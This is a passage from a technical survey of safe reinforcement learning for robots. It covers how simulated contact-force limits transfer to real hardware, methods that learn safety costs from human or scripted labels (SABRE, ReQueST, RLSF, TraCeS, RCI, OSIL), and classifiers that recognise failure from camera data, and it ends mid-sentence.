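Forces of the wrong size are harder to notice, because the simulated robot looks normal. Suppose the arm earns more reward for working faster, and each episode contains one unavoidable bump against the cupboard. If the simulated cupboard has a stiffness of 10,000 N/m, the arm can learn to bump it at 2 metres per second and stay just within the 200 N limit. If the real cupboard has a stiffness of 100,000 N/m, the same bump produces 632 N. If the two stiffnesses are swapped, the arm learns to slow to 0.63 metres per second, even though it could bump the real cupboard at 2 metres per second without exceeding the limit.

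Checking the measured cost doesn't reveal these errors, because the same simulator produces both the cost and the measurement used to check it. Even if the robot always stays within the limit in simulation, this shows only that it meets the simulator's version of the limit.

### Bringing the simulated limit closer to the real one

Some limits carry over from simulation to real robots, as the joint limits did in Kim and colleagues' outdoor test. The physics engine computes joint angles, speeds and torques without modelling a hard collision in detail. The evidence that contact-force limits carry over is weaker, since neither Acosta and colleagues nor Schempp and colleagues trained a robot under a simulated force limit and then measured the force of its real collisions.

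The evidence is strongest for repairing known faults in the engine, as Zhou and colleagues did with the threshold. Softening the engine's response is riskier. When they limited the speed at which PhysX separates objects to 1 metre per second for whole episodes, LingBot-VA did better in the can task, but its successes fell from 18 to 10 out of 20 in a similar task with other objects.

Fitting the contact settings to real recordings improves the motion, but the fitted values may not describe the material. In Acosta and colleagues' tests, the best friction setting for the same cube on the same table ranged from 0.10 to 0.36 across engines, because it also compensated for each engine's other errors. To get the forces right, designers would have to fit the settings to force recordings, ideally made at the relevant speeds and on the relevant surfaces. Schempp and colleagues plan to estimate contact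 and material settings automatically.

Designers can also randomise the settings during training, so that the robot can't rely on one value. Acosta and colleagues note that randomisation works best over a small range, and that designers rarely randomise contact settings other than friction. The range and distribution affect the result. Suppose each episode draws the cupboard's stiffness from 10,000 to 100,000 N/m. At 1 metre per second, the blow exceeds 200 N whenever the stiffness is above 40,000 N/m. That happens in 67% of episodes if all values are equally likely, but in 40% if the draw is uniform on a logarithmic scale.

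The robot can't tell how stiff a cupboard is before touching it, so it has to choose one speed for all cupboards. With the logarithmic draw, one blow per episode and a budget of 0.1 violations, it can move at 0.71 metres per second. At that speed, it still hits the stiffest cupboard with a force of 224 N. A budget of zero would slow it to 0.63 metres per second, which would prevent violations provided the real cupboard's stiffness lies within the range.

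A stricter limit in simulation has much the same effect without randomising. If the simulated stiffness is 10,000 N/m and the real one might be ten times higher, the designer can lower the limit from 200 to 63 N, because the force grows with the square root of the stiffness. The robot will then be slower than it needs to be wherever the real surface is soft. A stricter limit also doesn't help with contacts that the engine fails to detect, and it makes phantom forces more likely to count as violations.

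For blows, the code could use the arm's speed just before contact instead of the simulated force. Acosta and colleagues' results suggest that physics engines reproduce motion better than peak force, and the time step affects speed much less than force. The designer then converts the force limit into a speed limit with $v=F/\sqrt{km}$, using a stiffness $k$ measured on the real surface. This makes the stiffness assumption visible in the cost. This method doesn't work for a slow push, because the arm can press hard while barely moving.

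A real force sensor avoids the physics engine's errors, but it can't easily replace simulation during training, because the robot would have to hit real things to learn. Schempp and colleagues' arm took an average of 32 minutes per assembly and completed only five runs, with people correcting the failures by hand. A wrist sensor also doesn't detect a collision at the robot's elbow.

A sensor also cannot prevent a hard blow by reacting to it. In the example with the stiffer cupboard, the force passes 200 N about 2 milliseconds after first contact, which leaves the motors almost no time to respond. Real force measurements are more useful for testing a trained policy at gradually increasing speeds, on a padded or expendable surface, and for correcting the simulated limit before the robot works near anything fragile.

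## Unsafe states labelled by people

A person can judge a robot unsafe when it holds a mug of tea over someone's lap, without measuring a force or writing a rule. Several methods turn such judgements into a cost. They differ mainly in which states they show people, because people can't label every state. A robot arm that makes 50 decisions per second passes through 180,000 states in an hour, and labelling them at two seconds each would take 100 hours.

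### From a judgement to a cost

In the simplest procedure, a person sees an image of the robot and a proposed action, and answers "safe" or "unsafe". The answer becomes a 0 or a 1, and a cost model learns from these numbers.

Watching the robot and stopping it takes less work. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025) had a person end each run when it became unsafe, and recorded the state at that moment as an error. Their system treats a new state as suspect if it lies within a certain distance of any recorded error.

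To set the distance threshold, the method measures how far each recorded error lies from its nearest neighbour among the others, then ranks these distances from smallest to largest. If the next error comes from the same source, its distance is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. With $N$ errors and a permitted miss rate of $\epsilon$, the threshold is the distance at rank $\lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon)\rceil$. For 25 errors and a miss rate of 10%, that is the 24th smallest. A miss rate below 1 in 26 would require a 26th distance, but there are only 25, so the system would have to treat every state as suspect.

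The guarantee covers missed hazards but not false alarms. It is relative to the person's labels and applies to the policy that person watched. A robot trained to avoid the suspect region behaves differently and may make new kinds of error.

The person's timing determines how cautious the cost is. Someone who waits for the collision marks the failure set, while someone who stops the robot when a collision looks imminent marks states nearer the edge of the backward reachable tube. Feldman and colleagues note that designers can also move the label several time steps earlier.

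### SABRE requests labels where rules disagree

*Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2022) presents SABRE, a method that starts with a set of candidate safety rules and one policy that the designers know to be safe, such as standing still. Each label eliminates the rules that contradict it. The robot may take an action only if all the remaining rules classify it as safe.

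Suppose every candidate rule has the form "reaching past a hand is safe if the gap is at least $g$ centimetres". A person has labelled a gap of 5 centimetres unsafe and one of 30 safe. So $g$ lies between 5 and 30, and the arm must keep a gap of at least 30. If the person then labels 18 centimetres safe, $g$ lies between 5 and 18, and the arm may reach past a hand with a gap of 18.

SABRE repeats these steps:

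1. Fix the set of policies that all surviving rules classify as safe.
2. Within that set, train a policy to reach states where the rules disagree about some action.
3. Run it for a batch of episodes. Afterwards, a person labels the disputed actions in the states it saw.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several times, then return to step 1 with the larger set of safe policies.

SABRE ends by training for the task's real reward, using only policies it has established as safe. The robot observes disputed states but never tries the disputed actions, so it doesn't need to have an accident to learn about it.

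Bennett and colleagues prove that SABRE takes no unsafe action during training and returns a safe policy. With high probability, that policy also earns a reward within $\epsilon$ of the best safe policy's reward. For episodes of $H$ steps, the number of labels grows roughly with $H^2\log(1/\epsilon)$, while the number of episodes grows at least with $H^4/\epsilon$. Tightening $\epsilon$ from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore about doubles the number of labels but requires at least ten times as many episodes. The number of labels also rises with the number of actions and the complexity of the candidate rules.

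Both the guarantee and the label count depend on realizability, the assumption that the true rule is among the candidates. Bennett and colleagues call this dependence a major limitation. Suppose the safe gap is 15 centimetres for an empty gripper but 40 for one carrying hot tea. No rule based on the gap alone can fit both cases. If people have labelled only an empty gripper, all surviving rules soon classify 25 centimetres as safe. The arm then swings tea past a hand at that distance, and SABRE never collects the label that would expose the mistake.

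One wrong label can cause a permanent error. Suppose the correct minimum gap is 15 centimetres. If an annotator marks a gap of 10 centimetres as safe, SABRE discards the correct limit and misses the hazard from then on. If the annotator instead marks 17 centimetres as unsafe, SABRE permanently raises false alarms for gaps between 15 and 17 centimetres.

Their experiment could not reveal such problems because the labels came from the true safety function, not from people. In a small simulated task with five steps per episode, SABRE took no unsafe actions and ended with near-optimal reward. It needed labels for only about 0.2% of the state-action pairs it encountered.

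### ReQueST shows people imagined danger

SABRE can request labels only for states the robot has observed. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) removes that restriction with a method called ReQueST. ReQueST trains a world model on recordings of the robot moving, then uses the model to generate imagined trajectories. The user labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral, and several classifiers learn from these labels. Each label has a fixed reward, and "unsafe" has the lowest. A designer could instead use the predicted probability of "unsafe" as a separate cost.

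ReQueST generates four kinds of trajectory for labelling:

- **Uncertain:** the classifiers disagree about it.
- **Apparently good:** it has the highest predicted reward, so a hazard in it is one that the classifiers have missed.
- **Apparently bad:** it has the lowest predicted reward, so the user can confirm a danger or correct a false alarm.
- **New:** it differs from everything labelled so far.

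The apparently good trajectories are especially useful because a trained robot would seek out the same mistakes.

In a two-dimensional navigation task, the robot started far from a trap during training and close to it in the test. ReQueST learned to recognise all the unsafe states, and its robot never entered the trap. Methods that requested labels only for states visited in training recognised none of them, and their robots failed in 75% of test runs. Reddy and colleagues had designed the task so that ordinary exploration would rarely reach the trap, and ReQueST could generate hypothetical robot positions anywhere on the map. The perfect score therefore confirms that the idea works, but it is little guide to how many hazards the method would find in a kitchen.

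All the users in this study were simulated. The world model also learned from random movements, which can lead a real robot into danger, although designers can reuse one world model for many tasks.

In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022), Rahtz, Varma and colleagues repeated the idea with paid contractors. Twenty people spent 160 hours steering an agent around a simulated arena with apples to collect and an edge to fall off. The researchers trained the world model on recordings of these sessions. Contractors then spent ten hours drawing curves over clips generated by the model, giving each moment a value between −1 and 1, with negative values near the edge.

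ReQueST's training involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than standard reinforcement learning, which needed over 900 falls even in the best case. The contractors' steering mistakes caused all the falls in ReQueST's training. Removing the recorded falls from the data made no significant difference to the trained agent's safety. The ReQueST agent collected two of the three apples on average, while the standard method collected all three.

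People get some warning with an edge, because they can see the agent getting closer to it. Rahtz and colleagues contrast this with a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor. The cup is safe until the gripper opens, so there is almost no near-unsafe state to label. They suggest that a world model might learn about such accidents from cheap substitutes, such as dropped plastic cups.

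### Fitting a formula to verdicts

Designers can also write the form of a rule and use people's labels to set its numbers. *Concurrent Learning of Policy and Unknown Safety Constraints in Reinforcement Learning* (Yifru and Baheri, 2024) does this with signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions that must hold over time. One of its templates requires the robot's position to always stay between two unknown limits.

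An expert labels each whole run as safe or unsafe. The algorithm searches for the limits that minimise the average of two error rates, the share of safe runs rejected and the share of unsafe runs accepted. Because the template applies at every step, the fitted formula gives a cost of 1 whenever the robot is outside the limits. This avoids having to work out which moment made a run unsafe.

Yifru and Baheri began with 20 labelled runs and trained a policy with a multiplier and a budget of zero. In each later round, they added labels for 50 new runs, refitted the formula and trained again. They stopped when enough of the new runs were safe, which took 300 to 850 further labels depending on the task.

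| Limit | Learned | True | Error between the two values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | −0.93 | −1.20 | False alarms |
| Right boundary | 1.064 | 1.0 | Missed hazards |
| Maximum speed | 3.35 | 3.21 | Missed hazards |

The speed formula classified every run in the evaluation data correctly, so none of those runs had a top speed between the learned and true limits. But a robot rewarded for speed has an incentive to reach speeds in that range.

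In another task, the formula had to locate eight round hazards, each with a radius of 0.4. Its average error rate was 5.3%, but it placed one hazard 0.6 away from its true position, so a robot could drive through the middle of the real hazard without penalty.

The "human expert" in these experiments was a script that computed every label from the true formula. The errors in the table therefore occurred even though every label was correct, and mistakes by human labellers would add to them.

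### Corrections that rule out constraints

A person can push the robot in a safer direction instead of giving a verdict. *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses such corrections to teach a constraint to a planner that repeatedly plans a short way ahead and carries out the first action of each plan. The constraint is a weighted sum of known features with $r$ unknown weights, and learning starts with a box containing all the weights considered possible.

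The method uses only the direction of each correction. Xie and colleagues assume that, on average, this direction points towards a better combination of task progress and safety under the person's own constraint. Each correction rules out part of the box of possible weights. The planner continues with weights from the centre of what remains, chosen so that every correction removes at least $1/r$ of the volume, where $r$ is the number of weights. Reducing the box to a thousandth of its size takes at most 10 corrections with two weights and 31 with five. If the true weights lie outside the box, the estimates drift to its edge, so the designers can see that something is wrong.

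The method also infers from each correction that the current plan was still safe, because people usually intervene before a crash. If a correction comes late, after the robot has crossed the person's limit, the algorithm discards every constraint that would have forbidden the plan, including the correct one, and so misses the hazard.

Xie and colleagues used scripted corrections in their numerical examples and then recruited 15 people for three further tasks:

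| Task | Successful trials | Corrections per success |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated drone flies through a gate | 89.3% | 15.7 |
| Simulated arm reaches through a slot | 89.3% | 16.5 |
| Real arm pours water while moving | 84.0% | 6.9 |

Wrong corrections were the main cause of failure. In one trial, a participant mistakenly sent the drone upwards at the start and could not correct the mistake. With the real arm, inexperienced participants sometimes made timid or ineffective corrections, and delays in recording them may also have contributed. A pouring trial counted as a success if more than 50 grams of water reached the sink, so the 84% success rate does not measure how much the robot spilled.

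All the drone's targets were above the gate, so people mostly corrected it near the top edge. The learned boundary matched that edge but missed the bottom one, even though the feedback was correct.

### What real annotators get wrong

Scripted labels are also common outside these methods. *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (2026) uses distance thresholds to decide which camera frames are safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe. *MANIGUARD* (2026) labels each time step with a program that checks it against formal rules. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method, which learns from human preferences, assumes feedback without noise or inconsistency.

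Unlike a script, people judging the table-clearing arm have only what they can see, and they could err in both directions:

| Source of error | Missed hazard | False alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | The annotator stops the arm late, so its approach counts as safe | Designers back-date the label too far |
| Near misses | A glass passes 1 centimetre from a hand and the annotator sees no harm | The annotator objects to a slow pass at a safe distance |
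| Hidden forces | A hard squeeze looks like a touch | A light touch looks like a blow |
| Viewpoint | The arm hides the contact from the camera | A glass in front of a hand seems to touch it |

People and simulators agree fairly well when the hazard is visible and the question is specific. In *SafeStage*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed reviewers 240 videos of simulated robots, each with its safety requirement. Measured against the reviewers' labels, the simulator's checks had a precision of 95.81% and a recall of 98.77%. These figures correspond to seven videos that only the simulator marked unsafe and two that only the reviewers did. In the seven, the reviewers may have missed a hazard, or the checks may have been too strict. Luo and colleagues warn that people may not see brief contacts or small violations of a required clearance. Their contact threshold is 0.1 newtons sustained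 over several frames, and a force that small may not be visible.

Agreement between people is a weaker test. In *PROVE* (2026), a second annotator matched the first on 95.4% of 1,000 robot runs, but they were judging task completion rather than safety. Even agreement that high could mean little for rare hazards, because someone who never reports danger is right about almost every clip.

*RoboGaze* (2026) uses a stricter procedure for videos generated by robot world models. Its seven annotators had four hours of training and a 30-clip trial. Two of them judged each clip independently, and a senior annotator resolved their disagreements. The team selected the senior annotators using kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance.

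People can time a contact in recorded video quite consistently. In *RoboInF* (2026), an annotator marked the same 24 contacts again at least a day later, and the times differed by 0.052 seconds on average. An arm moving at 1 metre per second covers about 5 centimetres in that time. Someone stopping a live robot also needs time to react. If that delayed the label by half a second, the arm would have moved 50 centimetres, twice its stopping distance.

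People also have to decide how long a contact must last to count as a violation. *SafeManip* (2026) compared its automatic checks with 100 cases that people had confirmed. Agreement was 100% when the checks ignored forbidden contacts of up to 20 frames, but fell to 75% at 40 frames. Too long a tolerance therefore misses hazards that people recognise. The cases were mostly violations, so they provide less evidence about false alarms.

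People may see a robot's motion better in person. Xie and colleagues' participants needed fewer corrections with the real arm than with the simulated one, which the researchers attribute partly to a better view. The pouring task may also have been easier to learn.

Some studies test human labels only where mistakes are unlikely. In *TraCeS*, a human annotator labelled runs of a simulated running robot without knowing which method had produced them, but only had to notice whether the robot fell over. A separate test in *TraCeS* flipped labels at random, which leaves out errors that people share. If a robot arm always hides the same contact from the camera, a second annotator will miss it too, and the agreement between the two annotators will make the label look reliable. Designers can look for such errors by comparing the labels with force readings or footage from a second camera.

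## Learning a cost from labels on whole trajectories

People can label faster if they judge whole recordings. Someone who watches a 20-second clip of the table-clearing arm and calls it unsafe has covered 1,000 steps with one answer. But that answer doesn't show which steps made the clip unsafe, and training can't correct the right movement without that information. Working out which steps were responsible is called credit assignment. The methods below compare many labelled recordings to find steps that occur mainly in the unsafe ones.

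### From segments to steps

*Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) introduces Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback (RLSF). Between rounds of training, an evaluator watches recorded trajectories divided into segments and marks a segment unsafe if any state in it is unsafe. Chirra and colleagues chose this rule because they expected people to be less consistent if asked to count unsafe states or use their own judgement.

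Let $p(s,a)$ be the estimated probability that a step is safe. A segment is safe only if all its steps are, so

$$p(\text{segment})=\prod_{t=i}^{j}p(s_t,a_t).$$

The obvious way to fit $p$ is to maximize the probability of the observed labels. The loss is then $-\log p(\text{segment})$ for a safe segment and $-\log\big(1-p(\text{segment})\big)$ for an unsafe one.

This fails on long segments. If the model gives each of 500 steps a 99% chance of being safe, the product is 0.0066. The model already predicts "unsafe" with 99.3% confidence without identifying any particular step as unsafe, so an unsafe label barely changes it. If an untrained model gives each step 50%, the product is about $3\times10^{-151}$, and a safe label produces a very large loss. When Chirra and colleagues tried this approach, the gradients, which determine how training changes the model, quickly vanished or exploded.

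They therefore replaced $1-\prod p$ with $\prod(1-p)$. Taken literally, the new term requires every step of an unsafe segment to be unsafe, which is usually false. But its logarithm is a sum over steps, so the product disappears:

$$L=-\sum_{\text{steps in safe segments}}\log p(s,a)\;-\sum_{\text{steps in unsafe segments}}\log\big(1-p(s,a)\big).$$

Each step gets the label of its segment, and an ordinary classifier can learn from the labeled steps. The classifier's loss is a surrogate that is never smaller than the original loss, so reducing it also lowers the upper limit on the original.

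Suppose a state and action occur $d_g$ times in safe segments and $d_b$ times in unsafe ones. Their share of the loss is $-d_g\log p-d_b\log(1-p)$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $d_g/p=d_b/(1-p)$, and therefore

$$p^*=\frac{d_g}{d_g+d_b}.$$

The cost is 1 if $p^*$ is below one half, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the arm passes a salt cellar, harmlessly, once in each of 30 safe segments and 50 unsafe ones. Then $p^*=30/80=0.375$, and the cost marks passing the salt as unsafe. This error occurs because the salt is on the way to the person's hand. Chirra and colleagues expect such false alarms to become rarer with more data or shorter segments. Shorter segments should help because they can separate the salt from the hand. More data will help only if the arm also starts to pass the salt on safer routes, since otherwise the ratio stays at 0.375.

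### Why the errors should be cautious ones

If the evaluator applies the rule correctly, an unsafe state never appears in a segment labelled safe. Its $d_g$ is zero, so $p^*$ is zero and the cost always marks it. The only errors are false alarms on safe states that occur more often in unsafe segments than in safe ones. The estimated total cost of any policy is then at least its true total, so a policy whose estimated cost is within the budget is also within it in reality.

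The proof assumes that every state appears in the labelled data, because the formula gives 0/0 for any state that doesn't. The proof also treats each state separately, whereas the neural network used in practice generalises between similar states and can therefore err in either direction.

A single unsafe segment labelled safe also breaks the guarantee. Suppose the arm passes over a hand in ten segments, for three steps each, and the evaluator marks all ten unsafe. In another segment the arm hovers over the hand for 50 steps, but the evaluator marks it safe because the arm hides the hand from the camera. Now $p^*=50/(50+30)=0.625$, so the cost misses the hazard in every segment. If the mislabelled segment had only three steps over the hand, $p^*$ would be 0.09 and the cost would still mark the hazard.

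Chirra and colleagues suggest that training tends to correct missed hazards, because the robot visits those states and the evaluator sees them again. False alarms last longer because the robot stays away from states wrongly marked unsafe. When they kept only the latest 100,000 steps of feedback, about two rounds' worth, the policy became too cautious. But RLSF requests labels only for trajectories that contain enough new states. If a wrong label has made a familiar state look safe, the robot can exploit it without triggering another request.

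### Results with scripted labels

In these experiments, a script that read the simulator's true cost supplied all the labels, one per episode, and the budget was zero in every task. In the Circle tasks, a robot earns reward for circling and must stay between two boundaries. The walking task limits the robot's speed.

| Task | Steps per label | Reward, true cost | Reward, learned cost | Unsafe steps, true cost | Unsafe steps, learned cost |
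|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Circle | 500 | 45.26 | 36.42 | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| Car Circle | 500 | 14.34 | 9.37 | 0.84% | 0.54% |
| Walker2d | 1,000 | 2,947 | 2,783 | 0.16% | 0.05% |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to RLSF, because the figures for the true cost come from the best training run, while those for the learned cost are averages over six runs. On Point Circle, the robot still averaged nine or ten unsafe steps per episode. Trained robots often exceed a budget of zero, even when the cost is correct.

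RLSF needed about 890 labelled episodes for Point Circle and 1,063 for Car Circle. In a separate comparison of ways to choose trajectories to label, RLSF's method of favouring those with new states used about 1,950 queries on average. Choosing at random or by the model's uncertainty used 2,000 queries and gave worse results.

Whole-episode labels did not work everywhere. In the Goal and Push tasks, the robot touches small obstacles only briefly, so a long segment contains very little evidence about which steps were unsafe. In three driving scenarios, the untrained car was so dangerous that nearly every long segment would have been unsafe. Chirra and colleagues labeled every step in all these tasks. Point Goal took 7,892 trajectories of 1,000 steps, or about 7.9 million labels, which would take a person about 4,400 hours at two seconds each. The Point Goal robot reached a reward of 24.65,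 close to the 26.16 with the true cost, but this result doesn't test credit assignment because every step had its own label.

### A looser budget and a different robot

If a cost's only errors are false alarms, a designer can compensate by raising the budget. Chirra and colleagues tried this in Car Circle, where the overestimate was large, and the robot performed better the more they raised it. The increase is safe only if it doesn't exceed the overestimate, which designers can't calculate in advance. If false alarms add 15 to the estimated cost, raising the budget by 20 permits 5 extra unsafe steps. The overestimate also depends on the policy, so a robot that finds a route with fewer false alarms can take more unsafe steps within the same budget.

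Chirra and colleagues also tested whether a cost learned with one robot works for another. They learned the cost with Point, a simple robot, and then used it to train the four-legged Doggo from scratch without new labels. The cost model received only readings from the sensors that detect goals, boundaries and obstacles, not the robot's own speed or acceleration.

| Task for Doggo | Reward, true cost | Reward, transferred cost | Safety, true cost | Safety, transferred cost |
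|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 2.69 | 2.00 | 0.63% unsafe steps | 0.18% unsafe steps |
| Goal, budget 40 | 1.45 | 1.20 | Cost 40.86 | Cost 37.31 |

Doggo was at least as safe with the transferred cost, but its average reward over three runs was 26% lower in Circle and 17% lower in Goal. The transfer probably worked because the labels marked places and collisions that are unsafe for both robots, whereas a cost inferred from demonstrations may depend on how the demonstrating robot moves. If the evaluator had instead marked the moment when Point could no longer brake, the learned cost would have suited Doggo less well.

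### A probability that can only fall

*TraCeS* keeps the product that RLSF gave up, but uses it to estimate the probability that no violation has happened yet. The evaluator marks whether a recording is acceptable up to some point, and later good behaviour can't undo a violation. A network that carries a summary of the trajectory so far estimates the factors in the product, one between 0 and 1 for each step.

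If one movement of the arm lowers that probability from 0.96 to 0.24, its factor is 0.25 and its cost is $-\ln 0.25=1.39$. A step that leaves the probability unchanged has zero cost, even late in a recording that is already clearly unsafe. To keep long products manageable, the system uses logarithms and limits how much a single step can contribute. Labels at several checkpoints also help locate the violation, because if a recording is acceptable up to step 20 but not up to step 40, the violation must lie between those steps.

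The designer chooses the share of episodes that should be acceptable, usually 90%, which becomes a budget of $-\ln 0.9=0.105$ on the average total cost. This budget is stricter than a 90% target on the average probability. Suppose 95% of episodes have an estimated probability of 1 of being acceptable and the rest have 0.01. The average probability is 95%, above the target, but the average cost is 0.23, more than twice the budget. So even a correct estimator can make the robot more cautious than the designer asked for.

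The experiments covered 12 simulated tasks with eight training runs each. A trajectory was acceptable if it contained at most 25 unsafe steps, but the learner knew neither the true cost nor this limit. A script labelled the trajectories every 20 steps, or every 5 in the shorter tasks. The average true cost ended below 25 on all 12 tasks, while PPO-Lagrangian, which was given the true cost, exceeded 25 on five. With only 1,000 labelled trajectories per run, the average costs stayed below 25, though the reward on Walker2d fell from 2,211 to 1,657.

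Labelling trajectories at checkpoints along the way mattered. When each of 5,000 trajectories had only one label, at its end, the average cost exceeded 25 on two of four tasks and reached 50.8 for a running robot called HalfCheetah.

In the same study, RLSF met the cost limit on seven of eight tasks, often with a cost below 6, but its cost averaged 33.8 on the easier Car Circle task. RLSF's guarantee assumes that segments labelled safe contain no unsafe states. In this study, a segment with 20 unsafe steps could be labelled safe, so unsafe states did appear in such segments, and the Car Circle result doesn't refute the guarantee.

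The learned cost also depends on the budget in the acceptability rule. In these experiments, this cost tended to peak near the step at which the total passed 25, though that step may be no more dangerous than the 25 unsafe steps before it. A designer who later wants to allow only five unsafe steps would therefore probably need new labels.

### Passing the blame back through time

*Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* uses a fixed set of recordings, with no option to request more labels. A supervisor stops each unsafe recording at its first unsafe step. The method, RCI, trains a network to predict from the steps so far whether a recording will end as unsafe. The cost of a step is the change in this prediction from the previous step. A correction at the last step makes the costs add up to exactly 1 for an unsafe recording and 0 for a safe one.

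Here are invented predictions for two recordings of the table-clearing arm:

| Step | Prediction, unsafe run | Cost | Prediction, safe run | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifts the glass | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Turns towards the hand | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Reaches the hand, or turns away | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.5 |

The last costs include corrections of 0.1 and −0.2. In the safe run, turning away cancels the arm's earlier cost, which is impossible in *TraCeS* because a factor can't exceed 1.

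Because the total costs match the labels, RCI provably allows the same policies as the original stop labels, however poor its predictions are. The proof assumes undiscounted costs. With a discount of 0.99, a cost moved 100 steps earlier counts 2.7 times as much, which makes the constraint stricter. RCI also preserves any mistakes in the labels, since the guarantee is relative to them.

The tests used 5,000 recordings each of a simulated car on a motorway and a robot arm that had to avoid a sphere. RCI cut violations to about a fifth, and the reduction on the motorway held whether the recorded driving was skilled, random or mixed. The loss of reward on the motorway was not statistically significant, but with five training runs per method, the test could easily have missed a moderate loss. On a very tight budget, the car kept large gaps and then left the motorway. The labels covered only closeness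 to other vehicles, so they did not penalise driving off the road.

RCI also learns which situations tend to precede violations, whether or not the actions in them caused the violations. If most of the recorded crashes followed a move into a busy left lane, RCI assigns part of the cost to that move even when it was harmless, as RLSF does with passing the salt.

### Ranking bad recordings above mixed ones

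*OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) uses even less information. Its learner gets 50 recordings known to be bad and a larger mixed set with no labels for cost or reward. In one Circle task, the mixed set had 673 recordings. Their average true cost was 130, compared with an average of 248 for the bad recordings.

The cost model gives each step a number between 0 and 1. Training compares a five-step piece of a bad recording with one from the mixed set and pushes the bad piece's total, $C_{\text{bad}}$, above the other. The predicted probability that the bad piece costs more is

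$$\frac{e^{C_{\text{bad}}}}{e^{C_{\text{bad}}}+e^{C_{\text{mixed}}}},$$

which is 0.88 for totals of 3 and 1. A second loss gives steps from the same piece similar internal representations, which tends to spread cost over neighbouring steps. The robot then imitates the mixed set while avoiding actions with high predicted future cost.

A five-second stretch of a bad recording may contain nothing bad, and a five-step piece is far shorter. *SafeMIL* (2025), which learns from similar data, acknowledges that such pieces get wrong labels. It therefore compares large groups of pieces, since the average cost of a group from bad recordings should still be higher. This works for harmless pieces that are common in all recordings, but a harmless movement found mainly in bad recordings would still look dangerous.

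Burnwal and colleagues report that OSIL outperformed the best competing method on safety by a factor of nearly 2.8 on six simulated tasks. When they replaced the learned cost with the true one, results were nearly the same on the three speed-limit tasks and better in the Circle task. In the Goal and Button tasks, the robot with the learned cost was safe but earned less reward, as one would expect from false alarms. Performance in the Circle task fell as the bad set shrank from 50 recordings to 5, because the remaining examples covered fewer kinds of bad behaviour.

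Ranking trajectories doesn't determine the scale of a cost. OSIL avoids this problem by using a penalty weight instead of a budget, but the designer has to tune the weight. For learners that need a budget, Li and colleagues add a safe or unsafe label to each trajectory and require each unsafe trajectory's total cost to exceed the threshold by a margin. They prove that this produces more high-cost trajectories than the same loss without a margin. The average may still be wrong, because it also depends on the margin the designer picks.

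### Wrong and late labels

All these methods compare many recordings, so a few random mistakes should partly average out. The label-flipping test in *TraCeS*, with 1,000 labelled trajectories per run, gave these average true costs, which should stay below 25:

| Labels flipped | Ant | Hopper | AntRun | CarRun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.3 | 18.0 | 23.0 | 21.4 |
| 5% | 15.9 | 33.9 | 21.0 | 17.8 |
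| 10% | 24.4 | 27.3 | 18.8 | 11.7 |
| 20% | 17.2 | 49.0 | 25.8 | 27.4 |

The one-legged Hopper exceeded the limit with only 5% of labels flipped. Reward also fell, from 494 to 310 on AntRun with 20% flipped. In the *TraCeS* test with a human annotator, HalfCheetah stayed upright in 66.7% of trials with 100 labelled trajectories per run, compared with 50.0% for RLSF. With three training runs per method, that difference may be due to chance.

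Burnwal and colleagues replaced 10%, 20% or 50% of the bad recordings in the Circle task with ones from the mixed set. Performance fell as the share grew, but at 20% OSIL still outperformed the other methods. Results were worse when the bad recordings contained low-reward behaviour. Those recordings were in fact unsafe, but in two tasks no method learned a safe policy from them, because 50 examples can't cover the many ways to do a task badly.

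*Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* tested mistimed labels by moving each stop up to 15 steps earlier or later. In a separate test, it flipped the labels of 20% of trajectories, so that unsafe ones lost their stop and safe ones gained one at a random step. Violations rose less with RCI than with the original stop labels or a classifier trained on them, and reward stayed stable. RCI spreads the cost over many steps, so the exact timing of the stop matters less.

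Human delays are a bigger problem than these random shifts because they all move the labels in the same direction. If a person always stops the table-clearing arm half a second late, every label is 25 steps late, and more recordings won't average that out.

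## Classifiers that recognise failure from sensor data

It is easy to see that sweets have spilled from a bag, but hard to define a spill as a rule about positions and speeds. If a person or a simulator labels individual images as safe or failed, a classifier can learn to tell them apart, and its output can serve as the cost. Because each image has its own label, the classifier doesn't have to work out which step of a recording caused the failure. The robot also needs a second learned model to predict which movements lead to a spill.

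### Why a spill has no simple formula

A collision rule needs little more than the distance between two objects. A rule against spilling an open bag of sweets would need the position of every sweet, the shape of the bag, and a model of how both move when a gripper pulls on the bag. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) points out that the robot's cameras can't show where the sweets are inside the bag. Toppling is easier to define, because a simulator can report the angle of a block. But a real robot doesn't have that reading, and a rule against touching the block would forbid harmless nudges.

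Their method begins with a world model that compresses each camera image into a list of numbers, the latent state $z$, and predicts the next latent state for a given action. A small classifier then turns $z$ into a margin $\ell(z)$, which is negative if the image shows a failure. For each labelled image, the training loss is

$$\max(0,\ \delta-\ell(z))\ \text{ if safe},\qquad \max(0,\ \delta+\ell(z))\ \text{ if failed}.$$

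The constant $\delta$ prevents the classifier from returning zero for everything. Once the margin has the correct sign and is at least $\delta$ from zero, the loss is zero, so training does not teach the classifier to distinguish a bag that is about to spill from one that nobody has touched.

### Present failure and future failure

The classifier recognises only the failure set, such as sweets already on the table. A safety critic is a separate model that uses the classifier's margins to predict whether failure will follow. The two are easy to confuse because both turn a latent state into a score. Nakamura and colleagues train the critic, $V$, with the update

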